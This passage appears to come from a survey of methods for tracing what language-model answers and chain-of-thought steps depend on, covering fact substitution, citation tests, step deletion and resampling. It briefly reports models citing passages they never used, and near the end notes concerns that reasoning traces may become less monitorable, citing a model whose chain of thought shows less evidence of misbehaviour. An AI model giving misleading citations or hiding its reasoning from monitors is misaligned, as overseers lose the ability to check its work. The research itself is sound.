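The recall figures are measured against reference answers that AI models produced, mostly by majority vote, with people reviewing samples and settling a small number of disputes. These answers record where the information in a claim appears to come from, which is closer to support than to dependence. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but smaller models computed the scores from the transcripts afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B's scores show which turns it would rely on to predict the assistant's words, and GPT-4.1 may have relied on others.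 Recursion still helped when Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the conversations and audit their own turns, though the researchers could score only the claims whose whole chain of sources survived the rewriting.

The final claim may not depend on the first source in a chain, even if every link is correct. Turn 24 might depend on the customer's message only for its sympathetic wording, while the refund claim depends on turn 24 only for the word "eligible". Both links would be real, but a different health reason would still have led to the same promise of a refund. To test whether the claim depends on the customer's message, an experimenter has to change that message and rerun the conversation from that point.

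## Replacing a fact with a false one

If the clinic's assistant learned the twelve-hour figure in training, deleting the sentence from the product sheet may not change its answer. The test then can't show whether the assistant used the sentence in the original run.

*Counterfactual substitution* makes the product sheet and the model's parametric memory give different figures. The experimenter changes "twelve hours" to "two hours" in the product sheet and asks again. If the assistant now reports two hours, its answer follows the product sheet. If it still reports twelve, the figure comes from parametric memory or from a copy that the experimenter missed. A sentence can therefore be load-bearing under substitution even though deleting it has no effect.

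The false value must be one that should change the conclusion. The clinic's power fails for up to eight hours, so changing the product sheet's figure from twelve hours to ten shouldn't alter the recommendation, even if the assistant relies entirely on that sheet. Most studies avoid this problem by asking questions whose answer is the replaced name or number.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the method for question answering. One of their passages reports that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. Using only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, they computed a *memorization ratio*:

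M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it adopts the substitute. If it keeps 20%, adopts 60% and gives some other answer to the rest, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But these models had learned to answer from a single passage. For a model trained with several passages, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and below 8.5% on another.

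### Editing every copy and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied substitution to answers that cite retrieved passages. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that also appear in the question.
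3. It replaces the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, the protocol classifies the claim as *contextual*. If it gives the original, the claim is *parametric*, meaning that it came from memory. If it gives neither, the protocol discards the case.

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is false but follows the passages. But when they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages.

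Abbas and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 800 questions per condition from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers.

| Model | Claims classified | From memory | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) |
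| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) |

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, mostly because of the difference between the smallest and the largest. Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model nearest to it in size, so model family matters at least as much as size. All six models are small by current standards, and nobody has checked whether the trend continues in frontier models.

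An early version of the protocol changed the text of each passage but not its title. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" was changed to give the year as 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title, and the protocol would wrongly trace the answer to memory. Human reviewers revealed the error when they disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Changing the titles too, and discarding cases where the question revealed the number, lowered the share of answers traced to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers, Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 16.2% to 2.4%, although only three such cases remained. Missed copies of a fact also distorted the deletion tests of Yuan and colleagues.

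### How far to move the number

The size of the change also affects the results. Abbas and colleagues ran two models with three ranges of false dates:

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models gave their original answers before anyone changed a date, so where those answers came from can't depend on how far the replacement date is from the original. How readily a model accepts the replacement does vary with that distance. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, and regard the smallest changes as the closest approximation to a test of where answers come from.

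*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had found the same pattern in older models. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source document gives as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document was altered to give that figure, but 20 mg again when the altered figure was 300 mg. Models also adopted a document's figure more often when they were less confident in their own.

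The prompt also affects the rate. When Abbas and colleagues raised the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to four, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 5.4% to 12.6%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that the instruction can even reverse which answer is right, since a model should answer from the document after "Based on this document" and from memory after "Based on your own knowledge". A rate from a substitution test therefore describes a particular combination of model, prompt and kind of false value.

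A more basic problem is that replacing a fact creates a conflict that was absent from the original run. When the passages and the model's memory agree, the model may use either or both, and the altered run shows only which one it follows when they conflict. A model that took a date from a passage might still reject an absurd replacement, and the protocol would then wrongly trace the date to memory. The opposite error would occur if a model had recalled the date in the original run but followed the passage in the altered one.

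### Models that object to the change

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false number but questioned it, a response the protocol had not anticipated. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 records, 25.7% of its total, it gave the false number, objected to the source and stated the number it remembered. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Forty-three of the objections occurred when the change was only two to five years, so they weren't all responses to absurd dates.

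Abbas and colleagues count these cases as contextual because the answer asserts the altered number. Excluding them would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators who judged a sample of 120 answers tended to attribute such cases to memory instead. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time, and in 15 of the 20 disagreements the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. An answer that reports both numbers arguably depends on both sources, which a two-way label can't express.

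Larger models don't reliably flag false information either. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models documents that argued for wrong answers to questions in health, economics and psychology. They used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without the documents. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. GPT-5.4 flagged it most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user.

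In a second test, the models used the documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. Nearly all responses flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones. The clinic's assistant would probably notice a false claim that the refrigerator stays cold for twelve years without power, but it might repeat a false figure of fourteen hours without comment.

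### Correct citations of unused passages

In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. In the altered run, such a citation points to a passage that contradicts the claim. The same citation would look correct with the original passages. For example, a reader who opened the original passage on the Seljuk Empire would find the year 1037 there, although the model would have given that year whatever the passage contained.

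Such a citation is correct but not faithful, in Wallat and colleagues' sense. The distinction affects how much confidence a citation should add. An answer drawn from the cited passage is subject to the passage's reliability, including its errors. If the model wrote the answer from memory and then looked for a match, the passage is still evidence that the answer is true, but checking it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

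Wallat and colleagues tested for this by adding words instead of replacing a value. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, and appended it to a passage that didn't support the claim. Then they asked again and checked whether the model cited that passage. It did so in 12% of cases when they had chosen the passage at random, and in 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited. Khan and Bhuyan give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still in the context.

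Khan and Bhuyan's control measures how often the model cites the passage without the planted words. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, this rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original context. The control therefore can't explain why their rate of about one in seven is so much lower than 57%, and the difference probably comes from the model and the scoring. The control matters a great deal for passages that the answer already cited for another claim. The model had cited all of these before the planting, so the fact that it cited 79 to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterward is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

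Unlike planting, which tests what a citation depends on, substitution tests what the answer depends on. A model could take Ledger's name from the article but choose its citation by matching words. Its answer would then depend on the context, but its citation would misidentify the source. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might be following its instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, since the planted words do appear there.

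### Detecting the source without editing

Substitution requires a number that can be changed and a second complete answer from the model. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether less demanding methods could identify the claims that their protocol had traced to memory. They report each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen parametric claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen contextual one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

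| Method | What it compares | AUROC across the six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | The claim with the passages | 0.452–0.553 | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out | The claim's probability with and without one passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
| ConSens | The whole sentence with and without all passages | 0.619–0.751 | 0.70 |
| Token-level contrast | The disputed number with and without all passages | 0.697–0.877 | 0.79 |

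ContextCite fits a linear model to many random deletions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the only model it was tested on, it scored 0.507, which is indistinguishable from guessing, even with 64 deletions per claim.

Deletion methods do poorly because removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer and doesn't force the model to choose between two values.

The token-level contrast runs the model twice, once with the passages and once without, and measures how much the passages change the model's uncertainty at the position of the disputed number. If the model was already confident of 1037 without them, they change little, and the claim probably came from memory. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens this signal, since only one of roughly a dozen tokens carries the number. Measurements taken only with the passages present were useless, because the model is then confident of the number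 whether it came from memory or from the passages. Computing the scores also requires knowing which number to check. When the detector had to scan every number in an answer by Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

The entailment check uses a separate model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that it has to fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That holds in ordinary use but doesn't explain all of their results. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the checker was given only the cited passage, as it read after the replacement. None of the 35 parametric claims matched the number in the passage they cited, while 96.5% of the cited contextual claims did. Comparing the numbers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the checker scored 0.532 and rated the parametric claims as better supported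 on average. So the checker failed in that test partly because it was insensitive to the changed number.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Even the best detector mostly measures whether the model knew the number. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages and divided its claims by whether it could produce the number on its own:

| Could the model produce the number alone? | Claims | Kept the original number | Followed the altered passages | Detector's AUROC |
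|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 | 0.651 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 | 0.812 |

Knowing the number made the model more than four times as likely to keep it, so a detector of knowledge does better than chance at finding parametric claims. But even when the model knew the number, it followed the altered passages 87% of the time. Flagging every claim that the model could have produced alone would catch 29 of the 35 parametric claims, but would also raise 191 false alarms. The detector is also weakest among the claims the model already knew, where most parametric claims occur.

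If missing a parametric claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + c). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and on ASQA the detector's share never exceeded 0.45 for any model. When a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for each of the other models.

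### Training the overlap into a model

Abbas and colleagues had to infer what each model knew from its answers, whereas Trinh and colleagues controlled it by training models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Their test of sufficiency and necessity uses cybersecurity questions from the same benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, which has 1,987 of them. Three of the six passages for each question came from the training collection, so their content should be in both the context and the weights. The other three came from a collection excluded from this training.

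Trinh and colleagues ran four context attribution methods on each model before and after the extra training and compared how the methods ranked the passages. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability also shifted downwards after training. They consider this drop a fault, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. In a dependency audit, however, a lower score can be correct, because a model that has learned the fact may depend less on the passage for its answer.

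Trinh and colleagues then used the scores to predict which collection each passage came from. The best result was 0.52, while random guessing gives 0.5. For two of the methods, they assigned a passage to the context if it received more than an equal share of the total score (one-sixth with six passages), and to the weights otherwise. This rule can't distinguish a passage the model no longer needs from an irrelevant one, since both get low scores. The correct labels also record only whether a passage was in the training collection, so even a perfect result would show what the model had a chance to learn, not which source it used for a particular answer.

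### Renaming the premises of a proof

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, applied substitution to individual steps in a chain of thought. The test used 50 logic puzzles from ProntoQA, which are about invented categories, so the models can't know the answers from training. Each puzzle comes with a proof that lists the premises every step needs. In one puzzle, GPT-4o wrote that since bunpuses are belnuses and Rex is a bunpus, Rex is a belnus.

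To test whether this step depends on "bunpuses are belnuses", the audit replaces "belnus" with a new word, such as "zqbelnus", in every premise and runs the model again. If the model now concludes at this step that Rex is a zqbelnus, the audit records that the step depends on the premise. The audit also rephrases the premise without changing its meaning, to check whether rewording alone changes the conclusion.

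Compared with the proofs, the audit found 150 real dependencies, missed 33 and reported 39 that weren't there. The results are usually summarized with three figures:

precision = 150 / (150 + 39) = 0.794

recall = 150 / (150 + 33) = 0.820

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.806

A baseline that sampled five answers and checked whether they agreed had an F1 of only 0.343, because agreement doesn't show which premise a step needs. A second baseline, which made the same substitutions as the audit but only checked whether the text of a step had changed, had an F1 of 0.787. Most of the improvement therefore comes from changing the premises, not from how the audit compares conclusions.

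All 33 missed dependencies involve premises that introduce an individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus". The audit replaces "bunpus" with "zqbunpus" everywhere, so the premises become "Rex is a zqbunpus" and "zqbunpuses are belnuses". Even a model that reasons perfectly will still conclude that Rex is a belnus. Without premises of this kind, recall is 100% and F1 rises to 0.885.

This blind spot also explains the audit's most striking figure. Nakamura reports that 33 of the 50 problems (66%) had a correct answer but at least one step that didn't respond to a premise it needed, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". In all 33, that premise introduced an individual, so the figure isn't evidence of wrong reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered the same signal on 49 of 50 problems. An earlier version of the paper reported 28%, including two problems that the blind spot didn't explain. After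 Nakamura corrected errors in the renaming and in the matching of steps to proofs, the rate rose and the blind spot covered every case.

Renaming the category in only one premise can expose these dependencies. If Rex is a zqbunpus but the rule still concerns bunpuses, the rule no longer applies to Rex, and the proof fails at the step that uses it. Every later step may then change too, so Nakamura ignores a change if the step just before it also changed. Combining both kinds of renaming raised recall to 0.895 but lowered precision to 0.756.

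Nakamura attributes 36 of the original audit's 39 false alarms to GPT-4o's output varying between runs, even at the setting meant to make it deterministic. Nakamura suggests running each test three times and taking the majority result. The audit also failed to parse 12% of the comparisons. Counting these and the other unscored cases as negative results lowers F1 to 0.703.

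## Deleting and altering written reasoning steps

Nakamura's audit changed the premises of a puzzle and checked whether the written steps changed to match. An experimenter can also edit the steps themselves and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes that the power fails for up to eight hours, that the cheaper refrigerator stays cold for twelve, and that twelve is more than eight. If the assistant still recommends that refrigerator after the experimenter deletes the second step, then either the step contributed nothing or the rest of the text was enough.

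### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised four tests that researchers still build on. They mainly studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks.

1. *Early answering*: cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer immediately.
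2. *Adding mistakes*: replace one sentence with a wrong version from a second model, then let the assistant write the rest again and answer.
3. *Paraphrasing*: have a model that hasn't seen the question reword the beginning of the chain, then let the assistant continue.
4. *Filler tokens*: replace the whole chain with a row of dots.

The first two tests check for *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information a human reader would miss. The test with dots checks whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

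In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The assistant originally multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters inserted a sentence that gave the second figure as 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

The table shows results for five of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the experimenters intervened.

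| Benchmark | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by early answering | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

How much the answers depended on the chain of thought varied widely between benchmarks and was largely unrelated to how much the chain improved accuracy. LogiQA answers depended on the chain more than those on any other benchmark except AQuA, although the chain raised LogiQA accuracy by only one point.

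On all eight benchmarks, inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed more answers than cutting parts of it did. As with retrieved passages, a false value can reveal a dependence that deletion does not. But the assistant also rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each mistake, so some of the difference may come from random variation in the new text.

Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over having no chain. So for this model, neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation explained why reasoning helped.

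Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each model's answer changed when it reasoned first. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer changed less often with larger models and easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

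The size comparison shows whether a model needs its chain, but a model may also use a chain it doesn't need. For example, one that can add 264 and 964 unaided may still copy 1,228 from the sum it has just written. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *faithful* if it accurately represents the process behind the answer, but they acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe that process.

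The same problem affects a later version of the filler test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire chain with a single set of three dots, because earlier research had found repeated filler less reliable. It counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A change is good evidence that the answer depended on the chain, but the answer may stay the same only because the question was easy.

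In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) later used arithmetic problems that are harder to solve without writing, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe identified A only 18% of the time before the chain began, but 100% of the time at some point during it. Altering the internal activity for the chain could change the final answer, while altering it for the question could not. The prompts showed the model exactly how to lay out its steps, so the result may not extend to reasoning in a freer format. It does show that post-hoc reasoning isn't inevitable, even in models that solve nearly every problem in the test.

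### How few steps are individually critical

Chains of thought have become much longer since 2023. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The researchers used only chains that led to a correct answer. On MATH-500, the chains averaged between 21 and 62 steps, depending on the model.

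They called a step *critical* if deleting it alone made the answer wrong. In a separate truncation test, they stopped the model after one step, then two, and so on, until it gave the correct answer. They counted everything after that point as removable.

| Model | Critical steps, GSM8K | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Removable ending, GSM8K | Removable ending, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 69.0% |
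| QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 0.1% | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8.9% | 0.2% | 90.6% | 90.9% |

At most 8.9% of steps were critical. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half the chains. But the truncation test always keeps at least one step, so it doesn't show whether the model could have answered without any.

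In one chain of 86 steps, DeepSeek-R1 had what it needed to answer after the first step, which worked out where log x² is defined. The other 85 steps derived the same result again and considered questions such as which base "log" meant. But on a problem about converting between number bases, the model could not answer correctly if it was stopped anywhere before the last of its 45 steps.

The share of critical steps is low because the end of a chain usually contains the answer. For QwQ-32B, an outside model could always recover the answer from the last 5% of the chain. Lanham and colleagues had noticed this too, so they paraphrased only the beginning of each chain. If an experimenter deletes step 10 but keeps the conclusion the model drew from it in step 11, the answer stays the same. The airline assistant's earlier decision hid the role of the customer's message in the same way. A step can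 therefore be uncritical under leave-one-out even though the model would never have reached the later steps without it.

Zhai and colleagues also don't make clear which model answered in the leave-one-out test. They define redundancy by the model's own answers, but one caption describes a critical step as one whose removal changes "the judge's answer", and their judge was GPT-4o-mini. The difference could matter a good deal, because in the truncation test on MATH-500, 91% of Qwen3's steps were removable when Qwen3 itself answered, but only 31% when GPT-4o-mini did.

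They attribute the long chains to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. They prove that if further steps never spoil a solution, a model under such a reward can always improve its chances by continuing, so no finite average length is optimal. In practice, the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's chains on MATH-500 led to a correct answer only 44% of the time, compared with 93% at the best length, although harder problems also tend to produce longer chains.

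### Extracting a minimal core

Since single deletions say little about redundant steps, a natural next move is to keep deleting. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* does this to find a chain's *minimal core*, the smallest subset of steps that is sufficient for the model's original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The paper uses two tests of sufficiency. The looser one requires only that the model give the same answer from the subset as from the full chain. The stricter one compares the distributions over possible answers:

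KL(p with the subset ‖ p with the full chain) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

Testing every subset would again take too many runs, so the paper uses *greedy backward deletion*:

1. Start with all T steps.
2. Delete each remaining step in turn and check whether the others are still sufficient.
3. Of the deletions that pass, make the least harmful one permanent, for instance the one that lowers the answer's log probability least.
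4. Repeat until no single deletion passes.

For T steps, this takes at most T + (T − 1) + … + 1 = T(T + 1)/2 checks, which is of order T². Ten steps take at most 55 checks.

Greedy deletion leaves a locally minimal set of steps, meaning that removing any one of them loses the answer. This is a minimal sufficient set in the sense used for the bridge and the tunnel, but a smaller one may exist. If the three sentences about the bridge were steps in a chain and greedy deletion removed C first, it would stop at {A, B} and never find the smaller set {C}.

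Across four models and six benchmarks, the procedure removed 46% of steps on average, shortening chains from 9.9 steps to 5.3. The shortened chains gave the original answer in 86% of cases. Removing 40% of the steps at random preserved only 57% of answers, compared with 84% for greedy deletion of the same share. The procedure could remove 34% of steps on harder problems, compared with 58% on easy ones.

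The paper also measures each step's *necessity* in the full chain, typically as the drop in log probability when that step is left out. It sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. On average, the top three steps accounted for 65% of the total, compared with 30% for any three steps if necessity were spread evenly over 9.9 steps.

### How the figures fit together

Under 9% of steps are critical, even though a core keeps more than half the chain, because a step is tested for criticality with all the others present, while greedy deletion tests it after some others may already be gone. One of the paper's examples asks for a² + b² when a + b = 10 and ab = 21. The fourth step derives 58, and the sixth reaches 58 again by checking with the numbers 3 and 7. A model can copy the answer from either step, so neither is critical in the full chain. But once greedy deletion has removed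 one of them, the other may become indispensable.

The 65% figure is a share of the total effect and doesn't show how large that effect is. Suppose the top three steps have drops of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 nats, and the drops for the remaining steps add up to 0.03. The top three then account for two-thirds of the necessity, but deleting any one of them lowers the answer's probability by at most 3%.

The studies also used different chains. The models in the minimal-core study were asked to number their steps and wrote about ten, far fewer than Zhai and colleagues' models wrote on MATH-500. The studies share one model, R1-Distill-7B. On GSM8K, it needed only the first 1.5 steps on average in Zhai and colleagues' truncation test, but greedy deletion left it with 4.4. Different prompts and ways of dividing the chains into steps may explain part of this gap, but greedy deletion can also stop too early.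 The 46% is therefore best read as a minimum for how much of these chains can be removed.

### Why some answers don't survive

The paper doesn't explain why greedy deletion preserves only 86% of answers. The method accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, and the paper proves that the final subset is sufficient, so every answer should be preserved.

The most likely reason is that the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same text. If a shortened chain yields the original answer in 80% of runs, it has an 80% chance of passing a single check, but it will still fail in about a fifth of later runs. Greedy deletion makes dozens of these checks, so it has many chances to accept a deletion by luck. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a chain is either always sufficient or never sufficient.

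Other results in the paper are consistent with this explanation. Retention rose from 88% to 91% and then 93% as the sufficiency test became stricter, as one would expect if the looser test accepts chains whose answer is nearly tied with another. Other models gave the original answer only 88% of the time when they read the complete chains, compared with 85% for the cores, so most of the loss occurred even with no steps deleted. Measuring how often each model repeats its own answer when it rereads its own full chain would settle the question. Running every check several times would also help, but would take several times as much compute.

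### Links from one step to the next

All these tests measure effects on the final answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also measures how each step affects later steps. In the clinic example, this could show that "twelve is more than eight" depends on the twelve-hour figure, even if the last line is enough to determine the recommendation.

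Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question and the model's output into units. The score of output unit t is the average log probability of its tokens, given what comes before it. As in ContextCite, a linear model relates this score to the presence of the earlier units:

scoreₜ ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜxₛ + Σ βᵣₜyᵣ

Here xₛ and yᵣ mark which units of the question and of the earlier output are present, α and β measure the strength of each link, and γₜ is a constant.

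The experimenter removes one unit and runs the model once over the remaining text, which gives the probabilities of all the later units. With 5 units in the question and 20 in the output, 290 possible links can be tested with 26 passes, one for each removal and one over the original text. The number of links grows much faster than the number of passes, which grows linearly with the number of units.

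In the default version, the linear model adds very little. For each output unit, it has one unknown coefficient per earlier unit plus the constant, and exactly as many distinct measurements as unknowns. Without a penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient therefore equals the leave-one-out drop, so two steps that state the same fact will both score near zero, as duplicate passages do. A version that also removes random pairs takes twice as many passes, and it usually improved the results slightly.

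Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with attention masking, a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model's attention to a step and measures the KL divergence in later tokens. To judge the rankings, they removed up to a fifth of the units, starting with the top-ranked, and recorded how far the log probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3 to 19% better than the stronger of two versions of masking, depending on the model. The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 15–30%, but its results don't support gains that large over the stronger version. On a set of logic puzzles, AttriCoT's lead was under 4%, and masking was slightly ahead for one model.

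The comparison is also biased towards AttriCoT, because the method and the check both delete text and measure log probability. Trinh and colleagues found the same kind of bias in checks on passage scores. AttriCoT's advantage shows that its rankings predict the effects of deletion somewhat better, but not that they identify the steps the model reasoned from.

### Premises that a model names

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) identify links between steps without removing anything. They define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A language model reads the question and the chain up to that step, then lists the premises.

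On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in the reference labels, and 86% of the ones it named were correct. On a harder set of competition problems, the figures were 90% and 69%. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about finding every premise than about naming only correct ones, because a step may be impossible to verify if one of its premises is missing.

The links help find mistakes. Checking each step against only its premises leaves out irrelevant text that could interfere with the check, and this raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. This method also distinguishes a faulty step from an *accumulation error*, which is a valid step with a false premise. For example, if the refrigerator actually stays cold for only two hours, "twelve is more than eight" is still correct arithmetic, but the clinic can't rely on it.

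These links are logical, so they don't depend on who wrote the chain. They show which steps become doubtful if the twelve-hour figure is wrong, but not whether the assistant used the figure when it wrote those steps. Wei and colleagues' results suggest how much logical dependence and actual use can differ. They asked language models to rank earlier units by their importance for generating a later one. On GSM8K, even with the best prompting method for each model, removing the units the models ranked highest had only 43 to 71% of the effect of removing those AttriCoT ranked highest. Ranking units is a different task from naming premises, but the models' reading of a chain was a poor guide to the effect of deleting units.

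### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to deleting or editing steps is that the model then reads reasoning it would not have written. When Lanham and colleagues used long rows of dots, accuracy fell slightly on two benchmarks, perhaps because the model had seen little such text in training. Deleting a step can also leave a later "therefore" without its reason, and the model may respond to the break in the argument rather than to the loss of the step's content.

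A model may also notice an inserted mistake and correct it. In the television example, the false 20% contradicts the 24% in the question. An assistant that corrected it would return to 7.2%, and the test would count this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning even though the assistant had read its chain carefully. One remedy is to have the model write the step again and continue from there, so that every version is text it would plausibly produce.

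Regenerating a step doesn't help when the step plays no part in producing the answer. A model may reach an answer internally and then write out a calculation it didn't use. Deleting the calculation can show that it was unnecessary, but not what the model relied on instead.

None of these tests can examine reasoning that never appears in the text, and newer models may be writing less of the reasoning an auditor needs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers worry changes in training and further scaling could make chains of thought less informative. According to the system card for the company's later model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' chains do, though this doesn't show how much reasoning Astra does without text.

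## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen step

In *resampling*, the experimenter keeps the chain of thought up to a chosen point and has the model finish it many times. Each completed run of reasoning and answer is a *rollout*. This method avoids unnatural text because the model writes every version of a step.

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes, "I should compare how long each refrigerator stays cold without power." If most rollouts with this sentence recommend the cheaper refrigerator, and most rollouts with a different sentence in its place recommend the other one, the original sentence influenced the recommendation.

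*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied this idea to single tokens. It continued a text from the most likely alternatives at each position and looked for tokens whose replacement led to a very different outcome. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al.) works with whole sentences because a chain has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens and a sentence often makes a single point.

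### Counterfactual importance

*Thought Anchors* scores a sentence Sᵢ in four steps:

1. Keep everything before Sᵢ and generate 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ and continues to an answer.
2. Keep everything up to and including Sᵢ and generate 100 more.
3. From the first batch, discard every rollout whose Tᵢ means roughly the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare the final answers in the two batches by KL divergence.

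The result is the sentence's *counterfactual importance*:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(answer | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept) )

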